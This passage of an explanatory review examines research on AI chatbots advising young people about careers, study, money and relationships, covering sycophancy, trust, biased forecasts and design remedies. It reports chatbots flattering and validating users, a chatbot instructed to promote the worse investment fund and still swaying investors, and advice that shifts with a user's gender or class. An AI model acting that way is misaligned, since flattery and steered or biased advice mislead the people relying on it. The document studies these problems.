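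In another of the studies, 391 adults rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for understanding and validation, but no better for practical advice and new perspectives. In a further study of 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Part of the gap Cheng's team found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot.

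People don't always act on their intentions. In the UK trial, the overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people reported following advice, although flattery did in an exploratory analysis. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded actual choices by asking 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, such as how much to invest or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first spent a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

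The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, and the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was about a fifth smaller than among those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the points supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. The added flattery was therefore only enough to cancel the moderating effect of the chatbot's other information.

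These results suggest that a chatbot can be agreeable and still mention something the user has overlooked. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate. But the participants averaged 43 years old, and none of the decisions was about their own career or relationships. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects when someone's identity or pride is involved.

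The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery, probably because ordinary chatbots already provide about as much of it as people want. Offered a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% of Ibrahim and Hafner's participants picked the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version of a chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Similarly, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users trusted a deliberately objective chatbot less than an ordinary one, but making the chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary one did not increase their trust.

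### Why agreement doesn't show up in the weight of advice

A standard judge-advisor experiment can't detect the effect of agreement, because both weight of advice (WOA) and switch rate exclude cases where the advice matches the person's first answer. But agreement can still affect what the person does later.

Suppose the nursing student is 60% sure they would be happier on another course. A candid friend would agree 80% of the time if the student were right and 30% of the time if the student were wrong. The friend's agreement should therefore raise the odds from 1.5:1 to 4:1, making the student 80% sure. Agreement from a chatbot that always agrees should leave the student at 60%, but a student who mistakes the chatbot for a candid advisor will also end up at 80%.

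The student then talks to a tutor, whose reasons for staying should halve the odds. From 60%, the student would fall to 43% and stay on the course, but from 80%, only to 67% and leave. The chatbot has changed the decision, although the student favoured leaving both just before and just after talking to it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who believes the chatbot's evidence is unbiased. They tested the idea with 557 adults who tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot then supplied further examples. When these were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot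 also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. When the examples were chosen to contradict people's guesses, only 14% found the rule, so constant disagreement helped less than unbiased evidence.

Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that their more sycophantic chatbot didn't shift choices on average, but it raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors less. Experimenters could test whether such certainty makes people less willing to change a choice by measuring confidence before and after the chatbot agrees, then presenting good evidence against the choice and seeing who changes their mind.

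### Adolescents and a friend-like chatbot

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, asked 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 (average age 13), and a parent of each, to read two scripted conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student was upset that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt. One chatbot was friend-like, said it cared and ended with "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other was open about being a machine, said that AI has no feelings, and talked about what students in general experience.

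Among the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the one open about being a machine, and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 wanted to talk to neither. Parents were more divided, with 53% choosing the friend-like chatbot for their child and 29% the other.

| Adolescents' average rating (1 to 5) | Friend-like | Open about being a machine |
|---|---|---|
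| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in trust was statistically significant but the difference in helpfulness was not. That conclusion is shaky, because the difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust. The friend-like chatbot also praised the student more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of warmth from that of flattery.

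Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the chatbot that was open about being a machine, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Kim and colleagues describe them as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but their anxiety scores averaged 51, close to the 50 that is typical for their age. The 35 or so adolescents who preferred the other chatbot averaged 45, so the difference in anxiety comes mostly from their lower-than-typical scores.

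The participants read somebody else's conversation and made no decision, so the experiment shows which manner adolescents like and trust, but not whether that manner would make them follow advice.

### Who is most open to influence?

Some people may be especially influenced by AI advice even when it has no warmth. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, ran two judge-advisor experiments on attachment style, a person's typical way of relating to people close to them. Participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, with advice from either an AI or a person. In the first experiment, with 196 people, those with more attachment anxiety, which involves fear of rejection, relied more on AI advice than less anxious participants did, but no more on human advice. People who tend to avoid closeness showed no clear preference.

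The second experiment, with 248 people, used prompts to bring on a secure, anxious or avoidant state of mind and found the same pattern. Shu and colleagues suggest that anxious people find AI appealing because it can't reject them. If so, a friend-like chatbot might influence them even more, but the experiments didn't test one.

Teenagers' own accounts suggest how strong such attachments can become. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Users said the chatbots comforted them and let them rehearse difficult conversations, but they also described becoming emotionally dependent and replacing people with chatbots. Some felt guilt or grief over a chatbot they knew was artificial.

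These posts can't show how common such experiences are. People chose to write them, perhaps because their experience was unusually intense, and the researchers searched for terms linked to attachment and distress. A language model classified writers as teenagers based on their text, and in a test it missed about a quarter of the teenagers. The posts are also more about attachment than advice. *What Parents Can See* (2026) found one teenager's account of a peer who let the companion app Character.AI make daily decisions, but only 4% of teenagers' posts mentioned useful advice as a benefit.

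### The case for warmth

A teenager who expects a lecture may not ask for advice, or may stop listening at the first criticism. Validation could make them willing to listen to disagreement. This fits the dating experiment, in which the best answers accepted teenagers' feelings but challenged their interpretation. A chatbot can tell a student that it makes sense to feel miserable after a bad placement without agreeing that they should leave nursing.

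Conlon and Schwardmann cite older research on persuasion to suggest that mild flattery may help people learn. Their ordinary chatbot was agreeable and still moved people away from their first leaning, but adding flattery weakened the effect. They didn't test a chatbot with no flattery, which might have moved people further.

Cheng's first experiment tested this more directly, because the researchers wrote each answer in both a friendly and a machine-like style. The friendly style made no difference to whether people thought they were in the right. When the answer criticised them, however, it did seem to raise their trust in the AI's morals, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7. That trust might matter more over several conversations, if it keeps a young person talking to an advisor who disagrees with them.

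None of these experiments tested that possibility with adolescents. Researchers could ask teenagers about a plan of their own, have a chatbot raise the same objections in either a warm or a neutral tone, and record who reconsiders and who ends the conversation.

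## How good is AI advice on life choices, and can people tell?

Confident wording, warmth and flattery can increase a chatbot's influence without improving its advice. Recent language models give mostly sound general advice about saving and investing, but they overestimate pay in AI-related jobs and suggest less ambitious paths to students described as poor. People are not good at telling sound advice from bad. In a large experiment where one option was objectively better, a chatbot's bad advice influenced people almost as strongly as its good advice.

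### Four parts of a life choice

A student torn between nursing and law is asking several questions at once, and reliability means something different for each.

| Part of the choice | Example | What a reliable advisor does | When the student can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | What grades does the law course require? | Gives correct and complete answers | Today, with the university |
| Forecasts | What would I earn at 30? | Makes small errors and states honest odds | Years later, for one path only |
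| Fit with values | Is higher pay worth losing my evenings? | Recommends what the student would choose after careful thought | Perhaps never |
| Changes in values | Would nursing change what I want from life? | Describes how others changed, without treating that as the answer | Only after the change |

Many questions mix all four. The test questions in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) include whether to quit a job over unfair pay and whether to have a child under pressure from a partner. These questions have no single correct answer, but a response can still contain factual errors, for instance about employment law.

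Facts are the easiest part of AI advice to score. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) tested models on questions about admissions, visas and scholarships from ApplyBoard, the study-abroad company they work for. They scored accuracy separately from hallucination, or adding unsupported claims. This is useful because an answer could be correct about entry grades but include an invented scholarship.

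Factual answers can also depend on who is asking. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible for government benefits, even though eligibility does not depend on gender. An accuracy score averaged across all users would not show this difference.

### Forecasts of pay

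In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate annual pay for 2,004 American jobs. Half were AI-related, and the other half matched them on occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models' estimates exceeded the official standard wage for each job by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

A model that overestimated every salary by the same percentage would still rank the options correctly, so the difference between the two errors is more likely to mislead a student than either error alone. In a more controlled test, Trabelsi and colleagues changed only the job title. The AI title raised the models' estimates by 10.2%, although the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. Compared with a job that pays $80,000, the AI job would appear to pay about $8,100 more, when the real difference is about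 $2,100.

The models also often recommended AI when asked open questions. It was in nearly every top-five list of what to study and in 61% of those for careers. Trabelsi and colleagues don't call this a bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear.

The models had no web search and little or no time to reason, so a chatbot that looks up salaries may do better. But a student choosing a degree needs to know what jobs will pay several years from now, which a chatbot can't look up. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a student who picks computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is automating the simpler programming tasks that junior staff used to do.

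### A lifetime of financial advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, estimated what would happen to people who followed a model's financial advice all their lives. They had about 1,000 American adults write prompts that described their finances and asked how much to spend and how to invest. They simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they took a prompt from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's changes in pay, employment and share prices.

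Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. A third of respondents owned no shares, whereas more than 99% of the simulated people who followed the advice came to own some, mostly through diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents at every age had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost all the simulated people had a substantial buffer by age 30.

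The advice on spending after a job loss was poor. Income fell by about half, and people who followed the advice cut their spending by about half too, even when they had savings. According to the theory, they should hardly have cut it at all. The cut was smaller when the researchers replaced people's own prompts with a detailed one that set out the person's finances and assumptions about the economy. GPT-5.2 also recommended saving so much that the advice would suit only someone who cares more about next year's spending than this year's.

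These results assume that people follow every recommendation, and they depend on how the second model interpreted the advice. In one example, GPT-5.2 told a 22-year-old earning $29,480 to build an emergency fund first, starting with $1,000 and growing to three to six months of essential expenses. The second model turned this into $1,000 in bonds and $5,633 in shares. Someone who followed the advice as written would probably have bought far fewer shares that year.

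Women's prompts also led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller share of risky assets. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that didn't mention gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". GPT-5.2 recommended a risky share 0.9 percentage points lower for prompts written by women than for men's prompts with the same label. Among authors of the same gender, the female label lowered the share by 0.5 points. So about two-thirds of the gap came from what people wrote and one-third from the label.

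The label's effect could reflect a stereotype or a reasonable guess about differences in circumstances. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that there is no clear benchmark for how advice should vary between groups. So even for financial advice, where theory provides a standard, researchers can't fully assess how well it fits the person.

### Courses and careers for richer and poorer students

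Course and career advice has no equivalent of life-cycle theory, but researchers can change one detail about a student and see whether the advice changes. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, on 900 descriptions of school students. Each description appeared once with just "a student" and 14 times with a label such as "low-income". The models played a school counsellor and chose one of four answers to each question.

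When the models knew only a student's label, they rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's on a four-point scale, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. The average effect of a label about wealth or class fell from 0.31 points to 0.08 when the description included average grades and attendance figures.

The biases didn't always match human ones. The models rated African American girls' college prospects above those of a student with no demographic label, whereas teachers have tended to underestimate African American students.

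People who ask for advice often leave out the details that reduce bias. Only 34% of Choukhmane's respondents mentioned a dollar amount when they described their finances. A student who writes "my family doesn't have much money, what should I do after school?" tells a chatbot little except that their family has little money. But a chatbot in a normal conversation can ask about grades, whereas Adamczyk's models could answer only with a single letter.

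*Where Should I Study?* (2025) also found that the reputation score of one model's university recommendations was 41% lower for "low-class" profiles than for "high-class" ones. Some of that difference could be helpful, since poorer students have more reason to care about cost. But the models tended to leave out top universities even though those universities offer scholarships.

Neutral instructions don't guarantee balanced advice. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model with biased instructions wrote career essays that matched gender stereotypes 74% of the time, compared with 35% under neutral instructions. But with neutral instructions, it still favoured a stereotypically masculine default for both women and men.

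Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, varied the social background given in questions to ChatGPT about decisions such as marriage, children and education. The advice tended to confirm the choices that people on low incomes already make, but prompted people on high incomes to reconsider theirs. Even when ChatGPT recommended the same choice, it gave different reasons to different groups.

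Ngangoue and colleagues point out that people mostly know others like themselves, so advice from friends may only reinforce what their group already does. ChatGPT seems to give richer people more of an outside view than it gives poorer people. Poorer people may not have received worse advice, though, since the choice ChatGPT confirmed may have been right for them.

### Values, and choices that change them

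Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that a language model's choice between life stories predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. A model could do this by picking the more popular story, without any understanding of the individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two stories. Two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the more popular story agrees with 70% of people. That model would be wrong about the other 30%, so a young person with unusual priorities needs advice based on more than what most people want.

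Talking to a model can also affect what people value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote advice on real dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about their values. A short exchange with a model temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal focus, which combines openness to change with self-enhancement. If the same happens to a student choosing between a job abroad and one near a sick parent, going abroad may seem a better fit just after the chat than a week later.

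Some choices permanently change people's values. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what they couldn't have known beforehand, or changes their preferences and sense of who they are. Suppose a nineteen-year-old rates staying in their home town at 7 out of 10 and emigrating at 5. If they emigrate, they will come to value independence highly and rate emigrating at 8 and staying at 4, so they will think they chose well whether they stay or leave.

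Even if a chatbot predicted all four ratings perfectly, that wouldn't settle the choice, since the ratings don't show whether present or future values should count. Comparing the 8 with the 7 doesn't help, because they come from people who want different things.

Ji argues that a score or ranking can make the future after a transformative choice look more settled than it is. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who distinguished between opting for a life-changing path, by facing it as one's own decision, and drifting into it. A student who accepts the first course on a chatbot's list may seem to be opting when they are really drifting. This is a philosophical argument, and Ji doesn't measure how often this happens. Predictions are still useful in transformative choices, because someone thinking of emigrating needs to know their chances of getting a visa.

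### Does influence follow quality?

Testing whether people can tell good advice from bad requires a choice with a clearly better option. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment with such a choice and 3,700 participants. Those in the role of investor decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

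For payments of 45 units, fund A is better, at 39.1 (43 × 0.91) against 37.8 (39 × 0.97) for fund B. For payments of 100, fund B is better, at 91.2 against 89.2. Index returns multiply both figures equally, so the better fund doesn't depend on luck or attitudes to risk.

Some investors chose a fund alone, while others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to a human advisor. Each advisor had to promote a randomly assigned fund. Human advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund.

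| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbots moved people further than lay advisors did, both toward the better fund and away from it. They also seemed to move people further than professionals did, but only 200 investors had a professional advisor, and neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

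The neutral chatbot influenced people almost as strongly when its advice was wrong as when it was right. Compared with having no advice, it multiplied the odds of choosing the promoted fund by about 3.9 when it was right and 3.3 when it was wrong. People followed the advice more often when it was right (87%) than when it was wrong (66%), but most would have chosen the better fund anyway, so the gap doesn't show that they judged the advice well.

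Being good at the task gave people only limited protection against bad advice. Among people who invested larger amounts, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

Strong influence is helpful if the advisor is usually right. If people responded to the neutral chatbot the same way regardless of its track record, it would improve their choices on average as long as it was right more than about 55% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to find the better fund instead of promoting one, it was right in 99% of tests, so the bad advice came from its instructions rather than a lack of ability.

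Investors using the bank's chatbot knew from a warning that the bank might profit from their choice, but this didn't detectably reduce the chatbot's influence. They didn't know which fund the bank profited from, so the warning gave them no reason to prefer either one.

Greubel and colleagues also tried to explain the chatbots' advantage over humans. Investors sent about the same number of messages to chatbots as to humans. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' advice as more persuasive (6.2 against 4.7 out of 9), and this statistically accounted for much of the advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written that advice, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite evidence that models favour AI-generated text when judging.

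*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) tested the effect of opposite advice on four questions, most of which have no right answer. GPT-4 wrote arguments for both sides of each question, and each of 1,814 Japanese adults read one argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. On whether to divert a runaway train and which surgeon to choose, people moved towards the side they had read, and arguments attributed to ChatGPT had about as much influence as those attributed to an expert.

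Some advice had no detectable effect. This was true of any advice on whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, and of ChatGPT's advice to take a smaller sum now instead of a larger one in a year. People who find decisions hard and fear getting them wrong were more easily influenced, but trust in AI made no difference. The comparison group without advice came from a separate survey, so the size of the effects is less certain. Still, the results fit the later finding that giving useless answers didn't reduce a chatbot's influence on people's judgments about a moral dilemma.

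### Why experience teaches so little

People who can't judge advice when they get it might still learn from the results. Suppose one advisor recommends the better option 80% of the time and another only half the time, and a person has no idea which one they have. If they find out after each recommendation whether it was right, five right recommendations in a row should make them 91% sure they have the better advisor.

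Life choices give much weaker evidence of an advisor's quality, because luck also affects how they turn out. Suppose the better option turns out well 60% of the time and the worse option 40%. The good advisor's recommendations then turn out well 56% of the time, and the poor advisor's 50%. After five good outcomes in a row, the person should be only 64% sure they have the good advisor. Five such choices could take a decade, and by then a different model would be giving the advice.

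Even this assumes that people can recognise a good outcome, but they never see how the other option would have gone. Feeling better afterwards is also weak evidence, because in the UK trial even following advice about a hobby was associated with higher well-being.

People may keep some mistaken beliefs despite a lot of experience. *Is Money Overrated?* (Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião, 2026) proposes a model in which people misinterpret their experience and so overestimate how much satisfaction extra income brings. Someone who makes this mistake might take a pay rise as proof that a chatbot was right to recommend the best-paid job.

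Researchers can learn more than any one person can by comparing many people who did and didn't receive guidance, as the Chilean admissions trial did. But the results come too late to help the first students who use a new chatbot.

### The advice young people would get otherwise

Human advice has many of the same faults. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research showing that teachers expect less of poorer students and are less likely to recommend them for demanding programmes than equally able classmates. Choukhmane and colleagues note that professional financial advice is often expensive, poor or distorted by conflicts of interest, and that it differs between men and women. In the Bayreuth experiment, human advisors who stood to earn a commission steered many people to the worse fund.

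Tim de Silva told Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI financial advice is imperfect but better than common alternatives such as asking relatives and friends or searching online. That is plausible, but his team compared the advice with people's actual finances, not with advice from their friends and family.

Good human advice takes time and knowledge that many families lack. *From Score-Driven to Value-Sharing* (2024) describes Chinese families who used AI tools to choose universities. The tools suggested around 200 universities, and families worked daily for about three months to cut the list to about 20. Some had been discussing the options with their children since the 10th grade. One parent in a small town said that local agencies and teachers mostly looked at scores and didn't know the children as well as their parents did. Students whose parents can't do this work can get the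 same list from the tools, but without that help in narrowing it.

Even biased human advisors have the advantage of differing from one another. A student who asks a teacher, an aunt and a nurse may hear three different views, but asking the same chatbot three times is likely to repeat the same bias. Some young people have nobody else to ask, though, so their choice is between a chatbot's advice and none. In the Bayreuth experiment, people who invested smaller amounts did worst among those who chose alone, with only 28% picking the better fund. This share rose to 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 16% when it promoted the other.

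## Which designs keep an advisor's influence in line with its reliability?

When Greubel and colleagues had a chatbot promote investment funds, it influenced people almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right. A better design would lead people to follow good advice more and bad advice less. Nobody has yet shown that any design does this for young people's life choices. Experiments on other tasks suggest that letting people check the advisor's answers helps, while most other designs make people follow both good and bad advice more, or both less.

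### Why less trust isn't the target

Suppose 100 students each disagree with a chatbot about whether a course leads to a professional licence. The chatbot is right in 60 cases and the student in 40. At first, students switch to the chatbot's answer 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. The table compares two ways of changing how often they switch.

| | Switch when the chatbot is right | Switch when it is wrong | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Students right at the end |
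|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 40% | 52 |
| A warning that lowers trust | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 70% | 46 |
| Help in spotting wrong answers | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 20% | 76 |

The warning and the help in spotting errors both halve over-reliance, but the warning leaves students worse informed than before. A study that measured only over-reliance would not show this difference. With a weaker chatbot that was right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, the same warning would be useful, raising the number of students who end up right from 48 to 54.

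Warnings may also fail to reduce an advisor's influence. In Greubel's experiment, telling investors that a bank might profit from its chatbot's advice made no detectable difference. Bregolin and colleagues found that advice moved people's guesses regardless of how good they thought it was.

### Asking for the user's view first

A chatbot could ask a student for a first answer before giving its own. The student can then compare the two, and is less likely to mistake the chatbot's opinion for their own. Judge-advisor experiments work this way, and in those that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people moved only 39% of the way from their first answer towards the advice.

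Committing to an answer can also make people stick to it. In three studies of advice from other people, Yaniv (2012) compared participants who had an opinion of their own with "blindfolded" participants who didn't. The blindfolded participants made more accurate estimates, because they weighed other people's opinions without favouring their own. They were also less confident and didn't realise they had an advantage.

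Whether answering first helps therefore depends on how good the advisor is. For example, a seventeen-year-old whose guesses about graduate pay are typically off by 15,000 might copy a chatbot's estimate, or might answer first and then move 39% of the way toward it. This example assumes that the student's and chatbot's errors are independent and average out to zero.

| Chatbot's typical error | Student's typical error after copying | After answering first | With the best possible weight |
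|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,400 | 4,700 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 8,300 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Answering before seeing the chatbot's advice protects a student well if the chatbot is poor, makes almost no difference if it is middling, and nearly doubles the student's error if it is good. This comparison assumes that the student would otherwise copy the chatbot. A student who already discounts its advice would gain less protection.

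Asking students for their own view before advising them has less of a downside when the question is what matters to them, since a chatbot has no better estimate of that. A chatbot could ask for a student's priorities before it recommends anything, but state a university's entry grades straight away. It should also accept "I don't know yet" as a first answer, because a student pushed into naming a favourite course may start defending a choice they made at random.

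### Making advice slower or costlier

*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (*Decision*, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants forecast geopolitical events, chose whether to request advice and from whom, and then decided whether to revise their forecasts. When advice carried a cost, participants requested it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did request it.

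The experiments also let participants choose who advised them, and they tended to pick sources that combined human and algorithmic judgment over either alone. But the source they picked made no difference to how they revised their forecasts, and having a combined source available didn't make them more accurate. Making people think about whether to ask for advice seems to have helped more than offering them a source they preferred.

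Charging for advice can increase the gain per request but reduce the total gain. Suppose a student asks a free chatbot ten questions, and each answer raises the student's chance of being right by 10 percentage points. The student can expect one more right answer in total. If a fee limits the student to the four hardest questions, and each answer raises the chance of being right by 20 points, the student can expect only 0.8 more right answers. A fee therefore reduces over-reliance partly by discouraging students from seeking some useful advice.

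A design that adds friction should add it to the recommendation and keep sources and official figures one click away. Making checking harder would protect overconfident advisors. When Sah and colleagues charged for feedback on an advisor's accuracy, only 35% of people with a confident advisor bought any. Fees are a poor form of friction for young people, because a fee that makes some students think twice will keep others from asking.

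A delay might work in a similar way, though it slows everyone down and the forecasting experiments are only indirect evidence for it. Delays are most justified before a step that people can't take back. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent Claude's drafts to partners and relatives and immediately regretted it. A pause before sending would let such users keep all of the help and give them time to notice that the message doesn't sound like them. The same pause would be harmful if someone urgently needed to know whether a symptom was dangerous.

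### Options and reasons in place of a verdict

A chatbot can describe the options and the case for each without recommending one, which leaves users less to defer to. This should help more than adding reasons to a recommendation. Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with none, which suggests that people weren't using the reasons to tell good advice from bad.

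Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated what an advisor recommends from the values it appeals to. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a standard questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

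- Go to the party, because being there shows your friend that you care. (This matches the participant's values in both decision and reasons.)
- Go to the party, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation. (Only the decision matches.)
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. (Only the reasons match.)

Each chatbot kept to its pattern throughout, and participants picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the chatbot that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. In 31%, they chose the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, and in 29%, the one that matched only their decision.

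Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it builds on what they care about. If so, that is encouraging, because a chatbot could challenge users without driving them away. But in 60% of the choices, participants still picked one of the two chatbots that backed the decision their values favoured. Only the third chatbot argued for the other side, so everyone who wanted to hear that side had to pick it. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. Someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the third chatbot was agreeing with them.

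For the study materials, language models wrote arguments from the same value for both options in every dilemma, and human readers could reliably identify the value in each. If a chatbot can appeal to a student's love of helping people to recommend either nursing or law, the appeal is not evidence for either career. This matters to designers because a student has to see both arguments to discover that the appeal works for either one.

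The experiment then moved from advice to action, asking participants which chatbot they would consult and which they would let act for them on six tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They could also choose none, and did so 12% of the time for consulting and 38% for acting. In a separate set of situations, they refused 27% of the time to let any chatbot draft a message to a friend. Participants' relative preference for the chatbot that matched them on both decision and reasons also rose by about 13 percentage points, though no chatbot was clearly ahead on these tasks.

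Park and colleagues found that people with stronger priorities refused help more often. They split participants into three groups by how far they ranked one value above its rival. The group with the weakest priorities refused all help with drafting 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the group with the strongest. This analysis was exploratory, but it raises the possibility that young people who are still working out what matters to them will delegate more to an AI advisor. The choices were also hypothetical, and the study measured which advisor people would use, not how much they would follow its advice.

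The Chilean admissions trial is better evidence that people can act well on information without being told what to choose, though its websites corrected a specific mistake about the chances of admission. A long, balanced list can be as unhelpful as no advice, as it was for the Chinese families who spent three months narrowing down about 200 suggested universities. When one option is plainly better, a balanced answer is misleading. GPT-5 mini could identify the better of Greubel's two funds 99% of the time, so a neutral list of pros and cons would have left out the most useful information the model could offer.

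### Explanations that people can check

Explanations are meant to help people see when an AI is wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this works only if people also find out the right answers. "Synergy" means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. The paper reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

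Few of these studies gave people a chance to learn. A typical study had 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies included a condition with such feedback.

| What participants received | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
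| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Hedges' g measures, in standard deviations, how much better or worse people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone. The clearest result is that people who saw explanations but never learned the right answers did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 of the 370 effects. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the tasks that come with feedback may just be ones where people and AI work well together.

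Synergy can be negative even when the AI helps. If a student gets 60% of questions right alone, an AI gets 80% and the two together get 70%, the student has gained ten points, but synergy is negative because the pair does worse than the AI alone. The measure also doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. In three studies with data on each trial, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning can therefore increase a good advisor's influence, which a warning can't do.

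Even in the laboratory, feedback does not fully correct how people weigh advice. Zonca's participants saw the right answer after each of 378 trials and still gave good advisors too little weight. Feedback on life choices is both noisy and late, and Berger and colleagues add that either problem impairs learning.

Designers could help young people judge an AI advisor's reliability by having them practise on facts they can check. Before relying on a chatbot's account of ten courses, a student could guess the entry grades for each, see the chatbot's answers and reasons, and then check the universities' own pages. Within half an hour, the student would know how often the chatbot was wrong about those grades and whether its mistakes followed a pattern. They would learn very little about its forecasts of pay in ten years' time, so the exercise should include a reminder that accuracy about entry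 grades doesn't show that the pay forecasts are reliable.

### Referral to a person

A chatbot that can't answer a question reliably can refer the user to a doctor, a careers adviser or a relative. It can err by not referring someone who needs a referral, or by referring someone who doesn't. Ending every answer with "talk to a professional" prevents missed referrals, but users will soon learn to skip the sentence.

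Referral also does little by itself to reduce a chatbot's influence. In the UK trial, half of the chatbots had detailed safety instructions that included referring people to experts, but the instructions made no clear difference to how often people followed the advice. Human advisors are also not always better, as those paid on commission in Greubel's experiment showed. A referral is most useful when it specifies what the other person can add. For example, a student nurse can describe a night shift, and an admissions office can confirm whether a course accepts a certain qualification.

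### What developers say they do

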